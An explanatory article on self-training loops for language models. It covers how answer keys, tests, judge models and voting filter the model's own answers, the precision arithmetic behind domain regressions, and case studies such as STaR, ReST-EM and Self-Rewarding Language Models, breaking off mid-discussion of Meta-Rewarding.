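# How the filter in a self-training loop decides which skills improve and which regress

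## What a self-training loop is and what its filter decides

A self-training loop improves a language model using text the model wrote. The model, called the generator, answers a large set of questions several times each. A filter then scores or selects the answers, and the developers train the model further on those that did well. The filter can be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a second model acting as judge, or a vote among the answers themselves. One pass of generating, filtering and training is called a round, and the developers usually follow it with another round using the new model.

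Self-training is attractive mostly because people who can write or grade good training data are expensive. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim of this line of work as relying less on such data. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add that human grades may provide little information where models already outperform people, and that frontier developers have no stronger model to grade for them. The precedent comes from board games, where AlphaZero reached superhuman play without human examples. But the rules of a game determine who has won, and most language tasks have no such automatic check.

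In a self-training loop, the filter is the main source of information about which answers are right. The model can already write both right and wrong answers, and training makes it write more of whatever passes the filter. Filters are seldom equally accurate in every subject. One that grades algebra reliably may grade history essays no better than chance, and the same model then trains on both sets of grades. This can cause a domain regression, in which one kind of skill gets worse, often unnoticed because the average score rises.

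### One round, step by step

1. The developers assemble prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks or chat requests. This choice already settles which domains the round can train directly.
2. The generator writes several answers to each prompt. It picks its words with some randomness, so the answers differ. If they were all the same, selecting among them could change nothing.
3. The filter scores each answer. The score may be a plain pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 10, or a rank against the other answers.
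4. A selection rule turns the scores into training data. It may keep every answer above a threshold, only the top few, or the best and the worst as a contrasting pair.
5. The developers train on the selected data, and the resulting model writes the answers for the next round.

The filter can exclude most problems from the training data. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight programs for each of 1,500 programming problems, and only 527 problems yielded a program that passed every test. Because the filter kept only passing programs, the other 973 problems added nothing to the self-generated data. The filter therefore changed the mix of problems as well as the quality of the answers.

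According to Song and colleagues, a round of self-training raises accuracy by at least the generation-verification gap (how much more accurate the filtered answers are than the unfiltered ones) minus whatever the model fails to learn from the filtered answers. They warn that not every measured gain is a gain in skill, because a model can score better on a benchmark just by learning the output format it expects.

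### What training does with the scores

In rejection sampling, the developers discard every answer that the filter rejects and fine-tune the model on the rest, which makes similar answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective as the log-probability of each answer, multiplied by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is not. In practice the multiplier is the filter's verdict, which can be wrong. A wrong answer counts as much as a correct one if the filter accepts it, and any correct answer that the filter rejects is left out of the training data.

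Direct preference optimization, or DPO, makes use of the rejected answers too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and then train the language model to earn high rewards. DPO needs no separate reward model. Each example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and training minimizes the average, over all such pairs, of

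loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model before this training. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the copy. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The logistic function σ converts its input to a value between 0 and 1, the model's implied probability that y⁺ is the better answer. At the start, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the logarithm for the preferred answer y⁺ rises relative to the one for the rejected answer y⁻. Because the loss depends only on the difference between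 the two logarithms, it can fall even when y⁺ becomes less probable, as long as the probability of y⁻ falls by a larger factor.

Each training step raises the likelihood of y⁺, lowers that of y⁻, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders contrary to the label. If a filter labels an incorrect answer y⁺, a model that was learning the true order therefore gets an especially strong push away from that order.

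Rafailov and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs that people had labeled. Iterative DPO draws new answers from the current model in every round, and the filter pairs them. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) use the score as a reward and compare each answer with the others to the same prompt. As *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out, a prompt whose answers all pass or all fail then gives no learning signal, so GRPO has a second, built-in filter that favors problems of medium difficulty.

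### Precision, recall and the false-accept rate

For a filter that passes or fails each answer, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the filter accepts. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the filter accepts; many papers call this the false-positive rate, and *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) calls it the blind-spot rate. Measuring any of these requires an oracle, which determines whether an answer is truly correct. The loop doesn't have one, because developers who had an oracle for every prompt would use it as the filter.

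Let p be the generator's accuracy in some domain, t the filter's recall there and f its false-accept rate. Correct answers make up a share p of the output, and the filter accepts a fraction t of them, which gives pt. Wrong answers make up 1 − p, and the filter accepts a fraction f of those. So

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the same ratio is a ceiling on what a model can achieve by writing many answers and submitting one that passes. Writing more answers raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct.

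Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, where t is the share of correct answers the filter accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Accepted answers are therefore more accurate than unfiltered ones exactly when t is larger than f. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a filter as its precision minus the generator's accuracy, which is positive under the same condition. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) sets the same requirement for a model that checks its own solutions. The check may be imperfect, but the solutions it accepts must be better than the unfiltered output.

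A filter can meet that requirement and still pass mostly errors. If it accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2), and the generator is right 5% of the time, only 19% of the accepted answers are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes this effect in DPO on mathematics: the weaker the generator is on a problem, the larger the share of its passing answers that are wrong. Heavy sampling makes this worse because it gives a very hard problem more chances to produce one passing answer and enter the training set.

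### Three domains in one loop

Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 0.30 in each of three domains, but the filter's rates differ by domain. The last column of the table shows the result of repeating the round three times, assuming that each new model is exactly as accurate as its training data and that t and f stay the same.

| Domain | Recall t | False-accept rate f | Accepted per 1,000 answers | Correct among them | Precision | Accuracy after three rounds |
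|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 410 | 270 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 640 | 150 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

In domain A, the model learns the skill from the data. In B, it learns nothing about correctness, because the filter accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (t = f), and any other shared rate would give the same precision. In C, it learns errors. Yet the average accuracy over the three domains rises from 0.30 to 0.40 after one round and to 0.47 after three, by which time C has lost more than half of its accuracy.

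Pooling the accepted answers also hides the problem. Of the 1,550 accepted answers in the table, 570 (37%) are correct, which looks like an improvement on 30%. Domain C supplies more of the training data than either A or B because the filter accepts most of its wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), on faulty test suites in reinforcement learning, concludes that "averages are the wrong resolution" for checking a reward signal.

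With DPO, the damage in C comes from pairs that rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If accepted and rejected answers are paired at random, 63% of pairs in A rank a correct answer above a wrong one and 2% do the reverse. In C, 14% are in the right order and 32% are reversed. The remaining pairs match two correct answers or two wrong ones, so they carry no information about correctness. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same dividing line for GRPO. Wrong answers die out when t exceeds f, hold steady when the two are equal, and take over when f is larger. Its training runs on a Python task, with artificial errors in the checker, changed direction at the predicted point.

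Real training departs from this arithmetic because a model does not copy its data exactly. When Zhou and colleagues trained on programs that had all failed at least one test, accuracy on the first try barely changed (−0.10 points), but the share of problems solved within eight tries dropped by 3.16 points. Their training set also contained reference solutions, which may have limited the decline. Low precision can therefore stall improvement before it lowers accuracy.

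The values of t and f can also change from round to round. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* describes the loop as a selection process that removes only the errors the filter can detect, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a judge working without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, which means its false-accept rate was 0.32 for the weak generator and 0.83 for the strong one. A domain can start in row A and move toward row C even if the filter stays the same.

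### Kinds of filter

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks filters by reliability. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by tests and other checks that run the output, then judge models, and last the model's own signals, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers. Self-improvement has been strongest with the more reliable filters, though Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. The more reliable filters also cover fewer tasks.

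A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so its false-accept rate for the formal statement is practically zero. It cannot check whether that statement captures the intended problem.

Answer keys compare a final answer with a stored one, and their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, with an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. In one audit, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and they were usually rejected because they differed from the stored answer in language, formatting or notation.

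Software tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting incorrect programs that fail only on inputs the tests don't cover. An automated attacker found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The kind of error also depends on who or what writes the tests. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes checkers automatically, because most tasks from real use come without one. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, its checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checkers more often accepted wrong ones.

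Judge models can score essays, advice and anything else that has no answer key or test, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At a generator accuracy of 0.30, only about 52% of the answers it accepted would be correct. Adding more judges gives limited improvement because they often miss the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on the same benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

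Voting needs no outside model because it treats the most common answer as correct, even when that answer is wrong. On the MATH benchmark, the accuracy of voting among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, levels off near 43%, although with enough samples at least one answer is correct for 98% of the problems.

Some filters do not select for correctness. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts STaR, an early loop that kept reasoning with a correct final answer, with Constitutional AI, which selects for adherence to safety principles. A filter that scores tone or safety may well have t close to f for arithmetic, which would put arithmetic in row B even if the filter scores tone or safety accurately.

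### Three routes to a lost skill

A skill can fall in such a loop through wrong selection, forgetting or narrowing.

Domain C is an example of wrong selection. The filter is more likely to accept a wrong answer there than a correct one, and training on the accepted answers makes the model worse in that domain. Because the filter causes this loss, replacing it with an oracle and changing nothing else should remove the loss.

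A model can forget a skill when its domain is missing from the training data, because updates for other domains change the weights the skill depended on. This can happen even if every accepted answer is correct. Wang and colleagues describe a possible case in Anthropic's 2022 study of RLHF, which trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The training lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language benchmarks but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on nearly all of them, so missing data do not always lead to a loss. A filter can cause forgetting indirectly by rejecting too many answers. With the recall figures for rule-based checkers above and an accuracy of 0.30 in both domains, 1,000 mathematics answers leave 258 to 279 correct ones in the training set, while 1,000 science answers leave only 105 to 174.

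Narrowing can occur even when the filter makes no mistakes. Selection favors the kinds of correct answer that the generator writes most often, and the rarer kinds disappear. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the most common correct method at the start eventually replaces all the others, even with a perfect checker. Song and colleagues likewise saw the effective diversity of answers shrink over successive rounds. Researchers usually detect narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Accuracy on a single try (pass@1) can rise while pass@k for large k falls, and the next round then has fewer distinct solutions to select from. Narrowing can also reduce transfer if the lost methods were the ones that worked on unfamiliar problems.

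If a loss persists with an oracle as the filter, forgetting or narrowing is the more likely cause. Adding prompts from the lost domain should repair forgetting. Narrowing can appear even in domains with plenty of accurate data, and more data of the same sort will not help. Both comparisons need a held-out set of problems for each domain that is never used in generation, filtering or training. The causes can also overlap. For example, an answer key that rejects correct answers in an unusual notation may have nearly perfect precision but still remove that notation from the training data every round.

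## Loops checked against known answers

An answer key is a nearly perfect check on final answers, so when a skill regresses in a loop that uses one, the cause is probably forgetting, narrowing, or something the key does not cover.

### The early loops

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early loop of this kind around GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with known answers but only a handful of worked examples. In each round, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to every question. They kept the reasoning that ended at the known answer and fine-tuned the original model on it, rather than the latest version, to limit overfitting.

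Such a loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a failed question adds nothing to the training data. To keep the model learning, Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization. They showed the model the right answer to each question it had missed, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning without the answer in the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone, 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly without reasoning, 68.8% after the basic loop and 72.5% with rationalization. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the loop raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%, and rationalization added only 0.6 points.

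In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop, ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from MATH, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a programming dataset. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

On MATH, accuracy reached 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. One round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, which suggests that repeating the loop helped. On code, most of the improvement came in the first round, and further rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. Scores on the training problems kept rising, and APPS had about a third as many problems as MATH, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. A better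 filter would not prevent overfitting. But the filter for code was a set of tests, which can pass faulty programs, and the experiment did not rule out those programs as the cause of the drop.

Singh and colleagues saw no major loss in other skills on any of the 23 varied tasks in Big-Bench Hard. They also found that, with the same filtering method, starting each round from the previous round's model instead of the original one gave similar scores on APPS but substantially lower scores on HumanEval.

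*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a loss in a different skill. The developers sampled several answers per prompt, kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it. Their third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. They noticed this by reading the outputs and give no figures. They then added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data, which they say solved the problem. This suggests forgetting, since older samples could restore what the latest ones lacked. The evidence is weaker than it would be from a loop with an answer key, because a reward model can give bad poems high scores, and the developers also replaced the reward model as better ones became available.

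### Three training schemes with the same answer key

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) looked more systematically for hidden losses. They used three open models and four benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They first fine-tuned each model on the benchmark's own training data. In every later round, the model wrote 50 answers to each training problem, and the researchers marked them right or wrong using the benchmark's labels.

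They then compared three ways of training on the marked answers. Iterative supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains only on the correct ones, as in rejection sampling. Iterative DPO trains on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The third scheme alternates between SFT and DPO. The table shows accuracy (%) after the initial fine-tuning and at the best later round of the best scheme.

| Benchmark | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
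|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 74.1 | 73.4 → 79.9 | 75.4 → 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 | 61.8 → 72.8 | 66.4 → 73.3 |
| MATH | 5.9 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 17.6 | 15.3 → 18.7 |
| MBPP | 19.0 → 23.6 | 35.2 → 37.0 | 44.2 → 46.4 |

Accuracy rose in every case, though picking the best round by its test score slightly overstates the gains. Accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. SFT gave LLaMA2-7B its best GSM8K score, and the alternating scheme gave the other two models theirs.

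Wu and colleagues then measured the variety of Mistral-7B's answers by counting distinct word sequences, using a sentence-embedding model to compare meanings and, for mathematics, counting distinct equations. Variety fell over the rounds on all three measures and under all three schemes, among both correct and incorrect answers.

To test transfer, they trained on GSM8K and measured accuracy on the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the alternating scheme lowered overall accuracy on algebra, while iterative DPO raised it. Under all three schemes, however, the gap between easy and hard problems widened. Wu and colleagues define the gap as

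gap = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

They conclude that DPO improved on simpler problems at the expense of harder ones, but the gap can widen even when a model improves on both. If accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on level 1 and from 10% to 12% on level 5, the relative gap would grow from 0.67 to 0.70. Singh and colleagues, who tested on the same kind of problems they trained on, found gains at every level of difficulty, with the largest on medium and hard questions.

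Because the GSM8K labels fix the correct final answer, wrong final answers cannot explain the fall in algebra. Forgetting could explain it, since the training set contained no MATH problems. Narrowing could also explain it, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may limit transfer. SFT and DPO used the same questions and answer key, yet overall transfer moved in opposite directions, so the result depended on how each method trained on the marked answers, not on the filter alone. DPO also preserved slightly more variety of meaning than SFT, which fits the narrowing explanation but does not prove it.

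Accuracy can also hide a loss of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as an "accuracy-first" method that often makes calibration much worse. The loop checks only whether the answer matches the key, so it does not discourage overconfidence.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key can check only a solution's final answer, not the steps leading to it. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that on a five-option question a model will be right about 20% of the time by chance, however bad its reasoning. They also tried to find more correct answers by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random. The model then reached correct answers through bad reasoning more often, and in arithmetic its written steps became meaningless and progress stalled. Rationalization has a similar weakness because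 the model is given the correct answer before it writes its reasoning. Singh and colleagues left it out of ReST-EM after preliminary experiments in which it produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

*Mining or Synthesis?* gives a formula for the size of the problem. If a is the share of the model's solutions that are sound, and e the chance that an unsound solution still passes, the share of passing solutions that are unsound is

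(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

This is 1 minus the filter's precision when recall is 1, where "correct" now means soundly reasoned. Suppose 5% of unsound solutions pass (e = 0.05). If half of the model's solutions are sound (a = 0.5), about 5% of the accepted ones are unsound. That share rises to 17% if only 20% of the model's solutions are sound, and to 71% if only 2% are. An answer check that accepts mostly sound reasoning in an easy domain can therefore accept mostly unsound reasoning in a hard one.

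Flawed reasoning is especially likely to pass the filter on multiple-choice questions, because a guess can be correct. GPT-J initially scored 36.6% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. If it guessed at random whenever its reasoning failed, only 21% of its solutions were sound, and about 43% of the reasoning that passed in the first round was unsound. Accuracy still roughly doubled, so flawed reasoning in the data need not prevent gains on the same benchmark. In a small study by Zelikman and colleagues, crowd workers were also 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's reasoning to the original model's on questions both had answered correctly.

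A check by human experts suggests that e varies between problems, although the formula assumes it is constant. *Mining or Synthesis?* grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a passing and a failing answer. The experts reread a sample of the passing answers and judged 28% unsound where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. If a problem's pass rate is roughly one over the number of attempts, these figures imply an e of about 0.22 for the easiest group and between 0.07 and 0.11 for the hardest. The unsound share therefore rose with difficulty, but less steeply than a constant e would predict. Two judge models also found the trend but put the share in the hardest group at only 24% and 13%, so an audit that relied on them would have missed at least half of the unsound solutions in that group.

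It is less clear whether these solutions make later rounds worse. In iterative DPO with 16 samples per problem, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.9% to 21.5% in the first round, then slipped to 20.7% by the fourth. *Mining or Synthesis?* attributes the decline to an accumulation of lucky solutions. But when the training sets were the same size, the model scored 21.4% with 16 samples per problem and 21.3% with two. If lucky solutions were the main cause, heavier sampling should have led to a lower score.

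Stronger evidence comes from changing what the filter checks. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained with rewards for final answers alone. They sorted its unsound but correctly answered solutions into six kinds:

- The most common was applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.
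- Some solutions tested a few cases and declared a general rule.
- Others assumed something convenient, for example that a triangle is equilateral, which happened to hold in the case that mattered.
- Some contained an error that did not affect the answer, such as a wrong sign on a number whose absolute value the question asked for.
- Numerical coincidences also occurred, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4.
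- In a "miracle step", the correct result appeared after confused working with no derivation at all.

Miracle steps probably come partly from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its top 64 guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds. If the model recalls answers from its earlier training, e will be higher on familiar problems, including those from public benchmarks. Larger models had the same weakness. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 problems chosen because they had exposed the weakness in the small model. The false-positive rate ranged from 13.8% for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini, both leading models in 2025. Rates on ordinary problems may be much lower.

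Mang and colleagues then replaced the final-answer reward with a reward model that grades the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. The filter had therefore caused a substantial part of the weakness in reasoning, even though it was right about the final answers. Some of the losses that Wu and colleagues measured could have the same cause, since their labels did not check reasoning either.

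### New ability or more frequent success

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the loop had taught Mistral-7B to solve new problems. They collected the test problems that a later model solved in one try and the initially fine-tuned model did not. Given up to 64 tries at each, the initial model solved nearly all of them, so the loop had mostly made the model choose solutions it could already produce. The evidence for this is weak on CommonsenseQA, because 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one. It is stronger for mathematics, where a random guess seldom succeeds.

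Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested this question on tasks whose answers can be checked exactly. Each task gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name or a date, and asked for a short program to perform it. An interpreter ran the program and compared its output with the required text, character by character. Strozzi trained the model only on programs that also worked on examples it had not seen, which removed most programs that fitted the two visible examples by luck. The table compares the starting model with the model after two rounds of self-training, on 200 easy and 200 hard tasks.

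| Model | pass@8, easy | pass@8, hard | pass@64, easy | pass@64, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 46.0% | 38.0% | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 46.0% | 61.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model solved more tasks with eight attempts per task, but the starting generator solved more with 64, on both task sets and in all four training runs. Even with an exact checker, self-training had made some solutions more frequent and others too rare to find. Over the same period, the training data became more varied, going from 2.79 to 4.05 distinct working programs per solved task, so monitoring that data alone would not have revealed that the model's range of solutions was narrowing.

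Strozzi's result covers two rounds in one small domain, and other experiments conflict with it. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k for their largest model at every k they tried. Strozzi also discusses ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, in which a much longer reinforcement learning run on varied tasks produced a model that could solve problems the starting model had failed in every attempt. Such failures can be misleading when the sample is small. In Strozzi's data, some types of task appeared impossible in a handful of trials, but the model solved 5% to 38% of them in a larger sample.

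Even a perfect checker cannot help a model learn from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that learning from those problems requires some outside structure, such as a curriculum. The arithmetic experiment in *STaR* suggests that hints can provide this structure. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit addition and close to zero on longer sums. Without rationalization, the step that uses hints, it generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after mastering those one digit shorter. With rationalization, it learned several lengths at once, and two-digit accuracy reached 32% after one round.

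## Self-Rewarding Language Models: better chat, lower scores elsewhere

Most chat requests have no answer key, so developers usually rely on human rankings or a reward model to grade answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead had a model score its own answers and then train on those scores. Its chat improved in each round, but its scores on most of the other tests fell.

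### A model that grades itself

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had written and ranked the answers. They used 3,200 examples to teach the model to follow instructions and another 1,630 to teach it to judge answers. Open Assistant had rankings but no written judgments, so they first fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 examples alone and used it to write judgments with scores. They kept the judgments whose scores put the answers in the same order as people had. They called the model trained on both sets M1.

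The judging prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage of the question, usefulness, clarity and expertise. No point depends directly on whether the answer is correct. The wording of the prompt greatly affected how well the model judged. Before any training in judging, the model agreed with human rankings of answer pairs 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described levels of quality.

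A separate model wrote new prompts in the style of the seed instructions. In each round, the current model wrote four answers to every prompt and scored each answer three times. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores, took the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest as rejected, and dropped prompts where the two tied. DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2, and DPO on 6,942 pairs turned M2 into M3. They decided when to stop training by having another model, Claude 2, compare answers to 253 general prompts, so a loss in a skill those prompts didn't test would not have stopped the run.

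Two side experiments show how much the results depended on the judge. Without the 1,630 judging examples, most scores converged on 4 out of 5, which left only 541 pairs for the first round and 429 for the second, and the models improved much less. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 11,254 answers with a perfect score, as in rejection sampling, but it did no better than the model trained on instructions alone (29% wins against 30% losses). The judge's scores were apparently useful for comparing two answers to the same prompt, but not for choosing answers to imitate.

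### Gains in chat, losses on benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 chat prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M1 won 9.94% of the comparisons, M2 15.38% and M3 20.44%. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models.

The gains varied by subject. AlpacaEval showed little or no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, but these make up only 52 of its 805 prompts and hardly affect the average. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the combined score for writing, role-play, humanities, science and information extraction rose from 8.55 to 9.10, and the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17. The first gain is larger in points but smaller as a percentage (6% against 9%). Gains in individual categories also overlapped between the two groups. Role-play gained 1.08 points, writing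 0.48, mathematics and reasoning 0.45 each, and coding and humanities 0.10 each, though humanities was already close to the maximum.

Yuan and colleagues also ran nine standard benchmarks. The table shows accuracy (%), with the original Llama 2 for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 2 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M1 to M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 80.20 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 | −5.79 |
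| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 57.40 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 | −4.38 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 50.70 | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 | −3.74 |
| Natural Questions | Factual recall | 25.30 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 | −3.62 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 56.80 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 | −2.57 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 82.80 | 82.92 | 81.94 | 80.79 | −2.13 |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a passage sensibly | 85.30 | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 | −1.70 |
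| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 68.90 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 | +0.03 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying science facts | 60.20 | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 | +0.80 |

Yuan and colleagues present these results under the heading "Self-rewarding models did not lose ability on NLP Benchmarks". They call most of the scores "roughly similar to the baselines" and add that some decline would be unsurprising because the training prompts had little to do with these tests. Their baselines were Llama 2, which averages 63.1% over the nine benchmarks, and the model trained only on the 3,200 instructions, which averages 62.7%. M3 averages 61.8%, so their description is fair for that comparison. But the loop began with M1, which averaged 64.4%, and two rounds of self-training lowered that average by 2.6 points. Any single drop could be partly chance, but seven of the nine scores fell in both rounds. On GSM8K,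 M3 still beat Llama 2, so a comparison with the original model would show a gain even though the loop had lowered the score.

Some of the lost points may not reflect lost skill. On several multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the model doesn't write an answer and is scored on which option it assigns the highest probability. Yuan and colleagues warn that such scores may not reflect a model's true capability, because their training is meant to improve written answers. This caveat does not cover GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model must generate an answer that matches the stored one, but those scores can be sensitive to style. Adding the judging examples to the initial fine-tuning raised GSM8K accuracy from 50.72% to 60.27%, even though the examples were evaluations of chat answers. If such data can move the score by almost ten points, a change in how the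 model writes could account for a fall of 2.57 points.

### Three possible causes

By the available measure, the judge improved. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs for M1 to 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. This makes wrong selection a less obvious explanation for the lower scores, but doesn't rule it out, because the test pairs came from Open Assistant, like the judge's training data, and an average over chat can hide poor judgment in one subject. If 6% of the pairs were mathematical, a judge that guessed on those and was right on 83.7% of the rest would also score 81.7%. Guessing alone would only stall a skill, as in domain B of the earlier example, so a decline would require a judge that tends to prefer the worse answers.

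A preference for long answers could have that effect. The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters with M1 to 1,552 with M2 and 2,552 with M3. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to be rated higher and that length may have contributed to the win rates. If the judge favored long answers regardless of content, and wrong answers in some subject tended to be longer than right ones, the loop would have trained the model to make errors in that subject. The growth in length also fits narrowing, since short, direct answers become rarer.

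Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller MT-Bench gains in mathematics, code and reasoning to the prompts, because the Open Assistant data contain few reasoning tasks. They give a similar reason for the benchmark scores, and compare the declines with the "alignment tax" that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, an earlier chat model. On this account, the model forgets skills that its training prompts don't exercise, and the remedy they propose, seed prompts from a wider range of datasets, would address that. But forgetting doesn't explain why the MMLU score stayed flat, since exam questions are also far from chat.

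The experiment cannot separate these causes. The training prompts and the examples used to train the judge both came from Open Assistant, so the subjects with the fewest prompts probably also had the fewest judging examples. Nobody reran the loop with an oracle in place of the judge or with more mathematics prompts. The results also give accuracy for only one answer per question, so they don't show whether narrowing occurred.

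### Controlling length and training the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes a sequel in which researchers controlled length directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to every prompt and scored each answer 11 times. The researchers then treated answers with similar scores as equally good. If S₁ is the highest score for a prompt and S₀ the lowest, the preferred answer is the shortest one that scores at least

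(1 − ρ)S₁ + ρS₀

The rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most (1 − ρ)S₀ + ρS₁, where S₀ and S₁ are the lowest and highest scores. If the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the preferred answer is the shortest one that scores at least 4.4, and the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most 4.2.

The first two rounds also trained the judge. The model, acting as a "meta-judge", compared pairs of its own judgments of the same answer, and DPO made judgments like the winning ones more likely.

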